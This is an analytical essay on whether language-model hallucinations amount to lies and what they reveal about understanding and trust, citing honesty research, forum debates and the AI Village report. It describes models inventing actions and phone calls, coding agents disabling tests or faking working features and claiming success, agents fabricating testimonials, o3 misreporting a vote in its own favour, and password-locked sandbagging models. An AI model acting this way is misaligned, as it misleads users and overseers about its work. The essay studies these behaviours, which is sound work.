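- The model represents the statement as false. In a human speaker, this is disbelief.
- The model aims to mislead the reader.

Hardly anyone disputes the falsity. The argument is about disbelief and intent.

### Evidence of disbelief and intent

In the bridge example, the model gave the opening year as 1931 instead of 1934. Anyone can look up the date and see that the statement is false. Showing that the model didn't believe it takes evidence about the model, for example that it answers 1934 in nearly every other conversation, or that it rejects 1931 when someone suggests it. Intent is harder to show. It would help to find that the model gives the wrong year only to readers who can't check it, or that it plans the substitution in its chain of thought.

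*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), defines a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model replies "Toronto", the model has lied, even though it probably didn't expect anyone to believe it. It has also lied if it generally knows the capital but gets confused and names the wrong city, because the definition doesn't require the model to represent the falsehood at the moment of writing. If it names the wrong city consistently across many different contexts, that counts as a genuine error rather than a lie.

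They chose this definition because it picks out the false statements that someone could in principle detect using only the model, with no outside knowledge of the subject. That makes it useful for building a lie detector, but it also counts a slip of the tongue as a lie, so it is a poor basis for an accusation. A report that a model "lied" in one of Anthropic's experiments doesn't necessarily mean that it was trying to fool anybody.

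It can also be unclear what a model believes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that contradicts itself may have different beliefs in different contexts, none of which is its "real" belief.

### The brownie links

A much-discussed case comes from OpenAI's system card for o1, its first reasoning model. A user asked o1-preview, the early version, for more references about brownies. The chain of thought included a statement that the model couldn't retrieve actual web addresses and so should format plausible ones. The reply listed a dozen nonexistent references, starting with a recipe on a site called Sally's Baking Addiction.

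OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in the model's responses, and it flagged 0.8% of them. Most of these, a little under 0.6% of all responses, were hallucinations. About two thirds of the hallucinations, or 0.38% of all responses, appeared to be intentional. OpenAI counted a hallucination as intentional if the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model was aware the answer was incorrect. These apparently intentional hallucinations occurred mainly when users asked for references that the model couldn't check without internet access. OpenAI was encouraged that the monitor found no case of the model deceiving a user for any reason other than satisfying the request.

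A 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, disputed this reassurance. (The post left out the figure for hallucinations, so its "two thirds" seemed to apply to everything the monitor had flagged.) The author asked o1-preview what users want when they ask for references, and it answered that they generally want valid links and that invented ones can mislead them. The model could therefore describe what the user wanted, but had planned to supply something else.

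The author suggested that training had rewarded plausible answers instead of correct ones. Suppose a second model graded o1's answers during training by how good they looked, without being able to open links or see the chain of thought. An invented link would score as high as a real one, and o1 could learn to plan for that. If so, the same thing should happen wherever a grader can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks good. As weak support, the author had asked o1 to prove a claim and then its opposite, and got a "proof" both times.

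Another participant asked why anyone thought o1 knew the links were fake. Language models memorize many web addresses, so a model may have memorized a page's address even if it can't open the page. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link as genuine when this participant asked about it. "Plausible" could also mean that a link was a reasonable reference to include. Someone replied that the chain of thought contrasts plausible links with actual ones, which suggests that o1 didn't expect them to work, but accepted that this wasn't conclusive.

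The skeptic seems right that the example doesn't establish disbelief. It shows that the model represented itself as unable to check the links, not that it represented any one of them as false. Someone who writes down twelve half-remembered addresses might give each an 80% chance of being right, which leaves only about a 7% chance that all twelve are. Handing over the list without a warning is still misleading, because the user will assume somebody has checked it.

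### o3's phone calls

The complaints about o3 in April 2025 concerned much bolder inventions. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects many of them. Peter Wildeford reported three clear fabrications in about ten hours of use, including a line in a draft email saying he had done something he hadn't. Albert Didriksen asked o3 about his chances of promotion from alternate to funded Fulbright scholar. It said about a third of alternates succeed and, when he asked for sources, cited private chats and in-person conversations. When a user called Davidad wanted somewhere to eat oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Transluce, a research lab, also found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and in one case the model claimed to have a laptop.

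These cases differ from a wrong birthday because the model did not have to rely on memory. It claimed to have made a phone call, but the record of the session was in its context and contained no calls, so ignorance is a poor excuse.

A commenter on the post thought some of the examples were lies and others were improvisation. The commenter's own example of improvisation was o3's habit of saying it had spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" reading a document. This claim is so obviously false that it will convince nobody, and the model could presumably work that out. The model would also gain nothing by being believed, since a user would much prefer the 36 seconds the reading actually took. A person given the same task might truthfully have said it, so the most likely explanation is that o3 was playing a human character and making up details as it went along, much as a pretrained model continues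 a story. The commenter conceded that o3 might have something to gain from the phone calls, but still thought it showed "open and brazen indifference to the truth".

This explanation fits the weekend of reading well, and it means that a false statement about the model's own actions isn't automatically a lie. It fits Wildeford's email less well, because the falsehood made the draft more persuasive and a recipient would have had no reason to doubt it.

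One complaint comes much closer to showing a lie, though it is a single anecdote. A user called 0.005 Seconds gave o3 a hard puzzle and reported that the model wrote in its reasoning that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user, then did so. If the report is accurate, the model internally represented the answer as invented and chose it for its effect on the reader, which amounts to disbelief and arguably intent to deceive.

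Mowshowitz wrote that o3 mostly didn't seem to lie to him, and thought his custom instructions might be helping. Right after he finished the post, o3 made things up about summer camps, and he wondered whether he had just been asking the right questions until then.

### Do models lie every day?

The same difference in experience led to an argument on LessWrong in November 2025. A post had argued that AI systems would share their makers' intentions more or less by default, and said that it is really difficult to make them dishonest by prompting. One user was baffled, saying that models lied to them every day by making up quotations, pretending that search results supported their story, and disabling tests in code before announcing that they had solved the problem.

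Another user hardly ever saw models lie. The user defined lying as knowing the truth and withholding it for some purpose, as when a seller says that a car has never been in an accident. By that definition, a small nephew who garbles the events of his day isn't lying, and neither was the user, who once absent-mindedly gave an official a weight of 240 pounds instead of 140. To this user, most of the false things models say looked like mistakes of this kind, and people on the forum were too quick to call them lies.

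The accuser's best evidence was that models invent quotations when asked for passages that support what they have just said, then apologize and invent more when challenged. Asked for an example, the accuser shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had to extract quotations from a large PDF. Nearly all of them were made up, and when the user asked for actual quotations, ChatGPT made up more.

The person who had asked for the example downloaded the PDF and tried the same prompt. The free version of ChatGPT immediately responded that it couldn't read the file, because the pages were images without searchable text. The paid version gave one very short quotation that was in the document, but when pressed for longer ones, it responded that it couldn't read the PDF. The tester concluded that it had produced the quotation from memory, and considered the episode a reliability problem. But the tester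 also conceded that hallucinations might be "misaligned lies" of a kind that is hard to remove, and moved slightly toward the accuser's view.

The accuser replied that random mistakes would be fine, but these quotations looked exactly like what would have earned the model a high score in training if they had been real. The accuser also thought it very likely that the model "knew" it couldn't read the file properly and didn't say so.

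The rerun slightly supports the accusation of lying, because it shows that ChatGPT can sometimes detect that this PDF is unreadable. That information was probably available to the model in the original conversation too. But the rerun may have used a different model or setting, and even if the information was available, the original model may not have used it.

A model that predicts what a supporting quotation would say will produce one that supports the point, whether or not it has any aim, so the fact that the quotations looked good is weaker evidence than it seems. Training that rewards convincing answers would strengthen this tendency, and the result would still look designed to please. Several participants took a similar view and suggested words such as "confabulating" or "bullshitting". One said that models know on reflection that the quotations aren't real, but not while they are writing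 them. That would still be a lie under Anthropic's definition but not under the used-car-seller definition, so people using these two definitions could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call it a lie.

The accuser had a better case in coding. Both sides agreed that models had largely stopped disabling tests, and one defender granted that a model that disabled tests and then claimed success was lying. But the accuser described a newer pattern in which an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, spends five minutes and more than 100,000 tokens failing at something hard, then substitutes placeholder data and says the feature works. Its failures are all in the text it has just written, so it is hard to see how it could have missed them. Another participant cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible tasks 35% of the time, even when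 instructed to report that a task was infeasible.

Someone then asked the user who rarely saw lies how much of their work involved coding agents. This may explain most of the disagreement, because a model answering a factual question in a chat often lacks the correct information, while an agent reporting on its own work usually has it. The accuser acknowledged that the models were still useful and that none of this looked like long-term scheming.

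### The AI Village emails

A participant in the same argument pointed out that models' untruths tend to be self-serving, and cited the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models there tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

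One of the agents' goals was to reduce global poverty, and they had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The only charity that replied, Heifer International, turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received its own rejection and understood it correctly. Its memory notes, which were part of every prompt it received, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of validation.

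The second batch of emails promoted a puzzle game, and its false claims did not start with a colleague's mistake. Sonnet 4.5 told the host of a channel that it had followed him "for years". Opus claimed that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials from them. The only reason given in the chain of thought for some invented user numbers was that growth figures would demonstrate relevance.

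Tekofsky declines to call any of this lying, because nobody knows the models' intent. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without finding a "smoking gun", her term for a chain of thought in which an agent states an intention to lie and then lies. Her best explanation for the Heifer emails is doublethink, in which the model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

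That restraint is reasonable for Heifer, since Opus did have a note saying that the charity had validated the tool. It is harder to defend for the teachers, because Opus had no source for them and its only apparent reason for mentioning them was to impress a journalist. The agents also nearly always oversold their work in these emails, whereas confusion alone should sometimes have led them to undersell it. But people also oversell when wishful thinking leads them to read a refusal as encouragement, and we don't usually call that lying. An agent writing a promotional email may also be copying the conventions of other promotional emails, many of which claim happy users.

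Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven, but it made up endorsements much as the Claude models had.

The report's account of o3 shows how a made-up detail can become a sincere error. When o3 lacked a piece of information, it often made up a placeholder, such as an account name and password. The agents' memories are compressed from time to time, and the note that the item was invented could be lost. After that, o3 would repeat the placeholder as fact, with nothing in its memory to contradict it. The placeholder might have been harmless at first, but an outsider who saw only the later repetition would naturally suspect a lie.

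Another episode is harder to excuse. Users asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should remain the agents' leader, and o3 reported a result in its own favor without checking. Sonnet 3.7 checked the figures and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

### Shameless guesses

In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander looks for a position between innocent error and lying by comparing a model to a student in an exam. As a student, he guessed on multiple-choice questions, as most students do. But he never wrote "John Smith" when asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, even though that answer had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and a blank had none. A student who invented a whole essay, including a historian called John Smith, would have an even smaller chance and would look ridiculous. Alexander argues that shame stops people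 from doing this, while a model has no shame and is trained in a way that rewards any guess that might be right.

Alexander originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", and he still likes that description. Friends talked him out of the title by arguing that the model has no better answer to give. "John Smith" is its real best guess, even though the model assigns it a very low probability of being right.

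But a speaker can disbelieve even their best guess. Anyone who gives "John Smith" a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right is 99.99% sure that it's wrong. In an exam this isn't a lie, because students and teachers both know that some answers are guesses. If a witness with no idea who robbed a bank told the police it was "John Smith", we would call that a lie, even if no other name was likelier. Readers of Astral Codex Ten made much the same objection. One wrote that the analogy works only in a classroom, and that a doctor who behaved like this would be a quack.

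So "shameless guess" describes the origin of many hallucinations well, but it doesn't settle whether they are lies. That depends on how sure the model is and on what the user can reasonably assume. A model that gives 1931 a 60% chance of being right and states it as fact has overstated its confidence, but it isn't asserting something it disbelieves. If it picks a stranger's birthday at random, it is asserting something it disbelieves, provided that it represents the odds at all.

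### Are deception features active during hallucination?

Alexander argues that the model knows what it's doing because researchers who look inside a hallucinating model see features related to deception become active. He made a similar claim in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Road To Honest AI*, where he wrote that models that hallucinate are lying, because "the internal pattern representing honesty goes down". He credited the method to a paper on representation engineering by Dan Hendrycks and others.

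The researchers gave a model pairs of tasks, one to do honestly and one to do dishonestly. In a simplified example, the model would be asked to name the capital of France truthfully and then to lie about it. They compared the model's internal activity in the two cases and extracted a direction, or vector, that separated them. They used the strength of the activity along this vector as a makeshift lie detector. Adding the vector to the model's activity made its answers more honest, even when the user had asked for a lie, and subtracting it made them less honest.

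The method therefore measures how closely a model's activity resembles its activity when someone has asked it to lie. In the training pairs, the model presumably knows the true capital and states a different one. In a typical hallucination, the model may not know the true answer. If the signal appears in both cases, they must have something else in common, and it need not be disbelief.

The detector may be responding to low confidence, as one of the paper's examples suggests. The model truthfully reported a grade of D-, yet the detector showed slight dishonesty there. The researchers found that the model had assigned probabilities of 39.8% to D, 37.3% to C and about 11% each to A and B. They took this as a sign that the model had considered lying, but a model that was unsure which grade to write would also spread its probability like this. If uncertainty is enough to set off the detector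 during a true statement, a signal during a hallucination may show only that the model was unsure.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed distinguishing deception from low confidence by checking whether the same features were active when the model said it was not sure but could offer its best guess. If they were, they would indicate low confidence. If they appeared only when the model concealed its doubts, they would be much better evidence of deception. Another reader cited brain-imaging studies in which true and false memories produced different activity even though people endorsed both equally, so an internal difference between true and false statements doesn't show that the speaker is aware of it.

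More recent work suggests that deception and hallucination look different inside a model. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) used more than 4,000 question-and-answer samples about named entities and trained classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers distinguished deception from hallucination with 81% accuracy. If the two were the same internally, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. The labels were imperfect, though. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, to check that the model had the knowledge it was supposedly hiding, and confirmed this in only about 76% of the deceptive cases.

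Lie detectors of this kind also transfer poorly. Wang and colleagues trained one on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested it on lies told in role-play. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random lie gets a higher lie score than a random honest statement (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Earlier researchers had reached 0.964 with this method on Llama 3.3 70B. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same configuration scored 0.696 and the best variant 0.816. The detector also did poorly on a model that Anthropic had trained to hide a goal. A detector that works poorly on a different type of lie can't show much about hallucinations, which may not be lies.

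### Telling an error, a guess and a lie apart

Most users can't look inside a model, but they can ask it more questions. The table shows what to expect if the wrong date for the bridge is an error, a guess or a lie.

| Test | Error | Guess | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question many times | Usually 1931 | Various years | 1931 while the reason to lie remains |
| Ask in a new conversation whether 1931 is right | Yes | Unsure, or inconsistent | No, it was 1934 |
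| Read the chain of thought | Recalls 1931 | May mention doubt | May mention 1934 |
| Remove the reason to mislead | Still 1931 | Various years, or abstains | 1934 |

Repeated sampling is good at exposing guesses. The three different titles that a chatbot gave for Kalai's dissertation can't all have been firm beliefs. Sampling is less good at separating errors from lies, because both can be consistent. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is of its answer. It cites research showing that a model can encode the right information and still fail to produce it. So even proof that a model has the knowledge doesn't prove that it disbelieved what it said.

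Sampling can also catch a lie if the model sometimes tells the truth. Suppose a model gives an honest reply in 4 of 32 attempts. If someone picks 4 of the 32 at random, the chance that at least one is honest is

$$1-\binom{28}{4}\Big/\binom{32}{4}\approx 43\%$$

even though a single reply would be honest only 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found this useful for questioning a model about hidden goals. With factual questions it needs more care, since a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right by luck.

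Their other results come from five setups in which they had good evidence that the model knew the truth. In two of them, an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 was under pressure to answer falsely. In the other three, Anthropic had trained a model to lie about something or conceal what it could do. Because these results measure how well the tests work on known lies, they don't show how many everyday hallucinations are lies.

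The researchers pasted the conversation into a fresh prompt and asked the model whether the assistant had said anything false. This worked fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, or 0.88 when they first trained the model on unrelated examples of honesty. Most people instead ask the model in the same conversation whether it has just said something false, which worked less well.

An admission under questioning is especially weak evidence. One of the models had been trained to solve math problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers left out the password and had the model write the user's next message, to see whether that would reveal an error. The model admitted an error in 77% of cases where its solution was wrong, but also in 40% of cases where it was right. If half its solutions were wrong, an admission would raise the chance of an error only from 50% to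 about 66%. The apologies that annoyed the accuser on LessWrong may show little more than a readiness to agree.

In these tests, giving the lie detector the model's chain of thought as well as its answer improved the AUROC by only about 0.02 on average. The largest gain, from 0.80 to 0.84, was for a model trained to follow coded instructions and deny doing so. A stated plan to deceive is strong evidence of lying, but the absence of one doesn't show that a model is honest.

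Changing the incentive is probably the most informative test. In one setup, researchers selected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the request was neutral but wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. They prevented refusals by writing the start of the model's reply. The facts hadn't changed, so ignorance can't explain the wrong answers. Because the researchers kept only questions that showed this pattern, the result can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is.

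They also tried to make the models more honest without teaching them any relevant facts. Across the five setups, training on unrelated honesty examples raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. A model that doesn't know the answer can't improve in this way and can only abstain more often.

The closest thing to an estimate for ordinary use comes from running these lie detectors on Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies to everyday requests. Most of the detectors flagged around 5% of the replies, which Wang and colleagues consider plausibly close to the true rate of dishonest replies. But their definition of dishonesty includes any mistake that the model could recognize as a mistake, and some of the flagged replies were simply inaccurate. The share of replies in which the model was trying to mislead anyone could be far smaller.

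## Does hallucination show that a model does not understand?

A hallucination usually shows that a model lacked a fact, or failed to retrieve it, and answered anyway. That is weak evidence that the model understands nothing. People who think it is strong evidence tend to rely on an argument like this:

- A mind that understood a subject would notice when it was making things up about it.
- Language models don't notice.
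- So they match patterns in text without understanding it.

In *Please*, the economist DeLong (2026) concludes from two examples that models are "compressed correlation engines, not minds". In the first, a chatbot said that a nonexistent book was the second volume of a fantasy series and made up a plot for it. A week later, it described a largely imaginary Europe during World War II.

The strongest version of the argument also discredits a model's correct answers. Someone who has read a novel can usually tell recalling a chapter from inventing one. If nothing in a model corresponds to that difference, its accurate plot summaries involve no more understanding than its invented ones.

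### Marcus's account

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, gives the best-known version of the argument that hallucination shows a lack of understanding. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think or take drugs, but a model's errors come from "a different underlying process". The model reconstructs which words are likely in a given context, whether or not the result is true. He adds that models can't distinguish truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work. Perfect training data wouldn't fix the problem, because the process that lets a model generalize also produces the errors.

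Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that confabulations "are exactly what people do". In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus replied that ChatGPT had claimed he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta, which he doesn't. He suspects the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus said he had never met a person who made up something so outlandish, except as a joke.

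Marcus allows that models may have some shallow understanding, but he thinks they lack "deep understanding", which would require a grasp of time, space, causality, objects and people that a system could reason with and extend to any subject. This is more careful than the three-line argument, but it makes the model's claim that he has a pet chicken named Henrietta an odd piece of evidence. The claim is plausible, and a grasp of causality wouldn't reveal whether it is true. The model had no information about his pets and generated a claim anyway. An impossible claim, such as that the chicken drove him to work, would have been better evidence that the model lacked deep understanding.

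### The student who guesses

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on shameless guesses is partly a reply to this argument. He describes people who regard models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string likely words together without any idea of their meaning. They consider hallucination so bizarre that no normal mind could do it. Alexander compares it to a student guessing in an exam to argue that the failure is an ordinary human one.

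In the student's made-up essay, Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, a cheap spirit made from cotton instead of juniper berries. The price of alcohol falls, drinking increases, and the backlash leads to Prohibition. The student knows nothing about cotton gins, but he understands that cheaper ingredients lower prices, that lower prices encourage drinking, and that a history essay should cite a historian. A teacher could fairly fail him on the cotton gin but would be wrong to conclude that he had no mind.

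The student also knows that he is making it up. Since a speaker can notice that he is inventing something and not say so, a model's confident tone is weaker evidence that it doesn't notice when it invents something.

However, this shows only that a mind could produce such an answer, and a model may produce it in another way. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that a person asked to complete "The cotton gin was invented in the year" uses a roundabout conscious process, while for a language model, predicting the next word is the basic operation. The reader compared the difference to that between a person and a calculator doing multiplication.

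Another reader objected that most people will stop guessing if they are given simple instructions and promised that their ignorance won't be held against them, while a model keeps the habit it learned in training. This objection is easier to test, and the evidence partly supports it. When Kalai and colleagues warned models about penalties, the models abstained more but still guessed too often.

### Human confabulation

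Another reply is that people can also invent things without noticing. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory was impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly said he was married with four children. Asked how long he had been married, he answered four months, but it had been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was also false.

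Henry was sincere, so he evidently didn't notice that he was inventing. But his second answer makes sense only because he understood that couples don't normally have four children in four months, and that adoption would explain it. He understood the subject and still didn't notice that he was inventing, so the first premise is false as a general rule.

Marcus makes an exception for hallucinations associated with disorders such as schizophrenia, so he could reply that Henry was ill. The best-known evidence about healthy people comes from experiments on "choice blindness". In the first of these, published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs and then had to explain the choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected. Participants reported the switch in only 13% of those trials, according to *Restoring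 sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

People do this with their politics as well. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements, and the site then showed them four of their answers. It had moved two of these just past the midpoint, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse. When participants were allowed to change the answers, they did not correct 55% of the altered ones. In a face-to-face version with 56 people, those who noticed that something was wrong assumed the mistake was their own.

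Grassi and colleagues doubt that these results show healthy people confabulating without noticing. In their main experiment, participants chose between photographs on a computer, and in 8 of 30 trials the screen then showed the one they had rejected. They had five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice, while the researchers measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened in the switched trials whether or not they reported anything, and participants had often noticed switches without mentioning them. Pupils might widen without awareness, and people who have just learned about a trick may like to think they spotted it. Still, the result suggests that many people in the earlier studies noticed the switch but were too polite or indifferent to mention it.

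Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how likable 20 faces were, then altered three of each person's ratings. Participants missed about 41% of the alterations. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. Most of them hadn't come to believe the altered ratings they had just defended.

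Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that healthy people make things up without noticing. But it now looks more like model hallucination in one respect, because in a model, too, an internal sign of trouble can fail to affect the answer.

The likeness is limited because in these experiments someone has tricked the participant, which is closer to a user asking a model a question with a false premise than to a model inventing a birthday unprompted. The subject matter also differs, since a model's typical inventions are about general knowledge. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* reports a patient with a severe memory disorder who confabulated most about episodes in his own life. He didn't confabulate unusually often on questions of general knowledge, although an earlier patient of the same researchers did.

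Clinical confabulation is more like a model's output in how believable it is. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. This patient also invented something wholesale, though he too had a neurological disorder.

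A single hallucination can't be like both the student and the patient, because the student knows he is guessing and Henry doesn't know he is inventing. People sometimes use the two comparisons interchangeably anyway. Alexander included a comparison with memory disorders in an early draft, then dropped it because he couldn't see how training would encourage that kind of error.

### Do models really not notice?

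The premise that models don't notice is false if "noticing" only requires an internal signal that distinguishes the questions a model can answer from those it can't. The experiments on abstention circuits found such signals. They also affect behavior, at least in some models, since the questions GPT-5-mini declined on SimpleQA were mostly ones it would have gotten wrong. These findings are hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood".

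But these signals seem to track whether the model has something to recall, not whether it is true. A model that had read the same myth in thousands of documents would probably show no sign of doubt about it. A signal that doesn't affect the answer is also a weak form of noticing. Marcus could therefore use a weaker premise, that models notice much less reliably than a mind with a good understanding would. This is plausible, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that their understanding is unreliable or incomplete.

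His claim that models "NEVER fact-check" is less accurate now that many assistants can search the web or run code before they answer, though it may describe a model that answers from its parameters alone.

### From one failure to general incompetence

Before ChatGPT existed, Scott Alexander argued that ridiculous mistakes don't show a general lack of understanding. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he takes Marcus to be arguing that GPT-3, then a leading model, couldn't have a model of the world because it made mistakes no human would make. Alexander put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what color the bears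 there were, the peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen.

One child is a tiny sample, and GPT-3 is long out of date. But nobody would say that the child or the peasant understood nothing about the world, so failing at one kind of question is compatible with competence at others. (The peasant's failure was also the opposite of hallucination, because he refused to say anything he couldn't vouch for.)

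Sometimes a model gets a fact wrong in one format and right in another. A reader of Alexander's 2026 essay reported that models could always name the murderer in a single Agatha Christie novel, but made up at least one when asked to list the murderers in all of them. Another reader tried this on Google's AI search. In the list, it blamed two falsely accused characters for the murder in *The Mystery of the Blue Train*, but it named the right murderer when asked about that book alone. It got *Elephants Can Remember* wrong both times, with two incompatible versions of the plot. Someone who saw only the list could not have told these two failures apart.

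Alexander thought people were similar to models. He could probably tell whether any given substance was a chemical element, but could name only about half of the 118 from memory. He said that a model, unlike him, would invent the rest.

A failure counts against a model's understanding when it breaks a basic principle of the subject. In the bridge example, giving 1931 instead of 1934 is not evidence about whether the model understands bridges. If the model said that traffic had crossed the bridge before construction began, and did not identify the problem when asked about it, that would be much stronger evidence that it does not understand them. Marcus had evidence closer to this kind in 2022, when he offered to bet that GPT-4 would still fail at physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected such failures too, but he pointed out that each model made fewer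 of them than the last. Tests of reasoning are more informative about understanding than invented facts are.

### "Humans do it too"

In his reply to Hinton, Marcus relies on a principle from cognitive psychology that the same error can have many different causes. The principle is correct, so Hinton can't infer from similar mistakes that people and models work alike, but Marcus can't infer from them that models lack understanding either. Marcus has other grounds, because he knows roughly how developers build and train these systems. If those grounds are enough, they would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, so hallucination adds little to his case.

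"Humans do it too" is a good answer to the claim that hallucination rules out a mind, because one mind that does it is a counterexample. It is irrelevant to how often models err. Suppose a librarian invents one reference in 10,000 and a model invents one in 20. The librarian's error shows that someone with a mind can invent references, but it is no reason to trust the model's bibliography. Marcus is right that human error does not fix a model's limitations.

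People often confuse claims about how a model works with claims about whether its answers are right. In the 2024 Hacker News thread *Oh My*, the user speckx shared a post by Tim Bray, a software developer about whom a chatbot had produced a largely false account. The commenter djoldman wrote that "LLMs ONLY produce hallucinations", because developers train them to produce text resembling their training data, not to output facts. Another commenter, zug_zug, called this pedantic, said that the only important question was whether an answer was right, and added that GPT-4 would beat most readers at *Jeopardy!* or a biology exam. Djoldman was talking about how the models work and zug_zug about how well they answer. Both could be correct, since a system that only predicts text can still predict the right answers to a biology exam.

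The same thing happened when sungho_ argued that hallucination was an ordinary engineering problem because developers keep reducing it, and drunkpotato replied that it was a fundamental limitation because truth means nothing to the system generating the text. As proof, sungho_ suggested asking a model to double-check its answer. If this works, it shows that errors can become rarer, but drunkpotato could accept that and still consider the limitation fundamental.

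The thread made more progress when both sides discussed behavior. The commenter willsmith72 objected that GPT-4 was terrible at hard programming puzzles, but after a short exchange, willsmith72 and zug_zug agreed on nearly everything else.

Another user, adolph, asked whether a model's output was so different from what human minds produce. Groxx answered that the model's output was less often correct, and that whether a model showed human-like cognition was irrelevant to its usefulness. Groxx then withdrew the answer, having confused two threads, and acknowledged that the question was fair.

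## How much should hallucinations lower trust in a model's answers?

Trust in a model's answer should depend on how often the model is wrong about that kind of question and how easily someone can check the answer. Most people on the forums accept that models hallucinate, but they disagree about how to treat the next answer that looks fine.

An argument on LessWrong, some time after GPT-5 came out, included most of the main points on this question. It started when someone asked for a way to filter out posts written with a model's help. One participant defended using models for nearly everything substantial, including looking for historical errors in drafts. This participant sometimes put the same question to several models and mostly didn't verify their answers. A critic objected that this only passes the problem on to another system with similar flaws. The defender replied that evidence doesn't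 work that way, and that although a model deserves somewhat less trust than a colleague, nobody double-checks every conversation with a colleague. The defender also compared the objection to people's past insistence that Wikipedia was "not a real source".

Critics replied that a colleague asked about 17th-century Spain or crop rotation will usually admit to not knowing, while a model is much less likely to. They added that users can't avoid errors by staying away from risky subjects, because in every field the questions a model gets wrong are close to ordinary ones it gets right. One participant's spot checks had gone so badly that they now used models only to find things people had written.

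The defender suspected that these experiences came from older models and different questions. The defender also claimed that models have absorbed how experts organize their field, and that they might invent details about bankruptcy law but would not invent the overall picture.

### Is a model like a colleague, or like Wikipedia?

The Wikipedia comparison is a good warning against dismissing a source because of its early reputation, but it's a weaker basis for predicting that people will come to trust models as much. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, and a reader who finds a mistake can fix it for later readers. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, and correcting it doesn't help the next person who asks.

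On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, hmijail pointed out that people who have learned to use Wikipedia don't cite it, because they go to its sources instead. The LessWrong critic who used models only as a search engine was already treating them this way.

The LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* raises a different objection to the colleague comparison. It argues that when people share words, they care mainly about the thinking behind them, and that as of 2025 a model's text has no such thinking behind it. One can accept this and still learn from a model, much as we trust a thermometer because its readings have been right before. But the comparison does miss that a colleague can usually explain how they know something, and will be embarrassed if it turns out they made it up. Without that, trust in a model has to rest entirely on its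 record.

### Do people know their limits better?

The claim that people admit ignorance more readily than models can be tested. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave computer-generated yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models and to paid online participants. The models and participants also estimated the probability that each answer was right.

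The participants answered 66% of the questions correctly, about as many as GPT-4o. They thought they had got 70% right, so they were overconfident by only 4 percentage points, compared with 20 to 60 for the models. Their most common estimate, given for nearly 35% of answers, was a 50% chance of being right.

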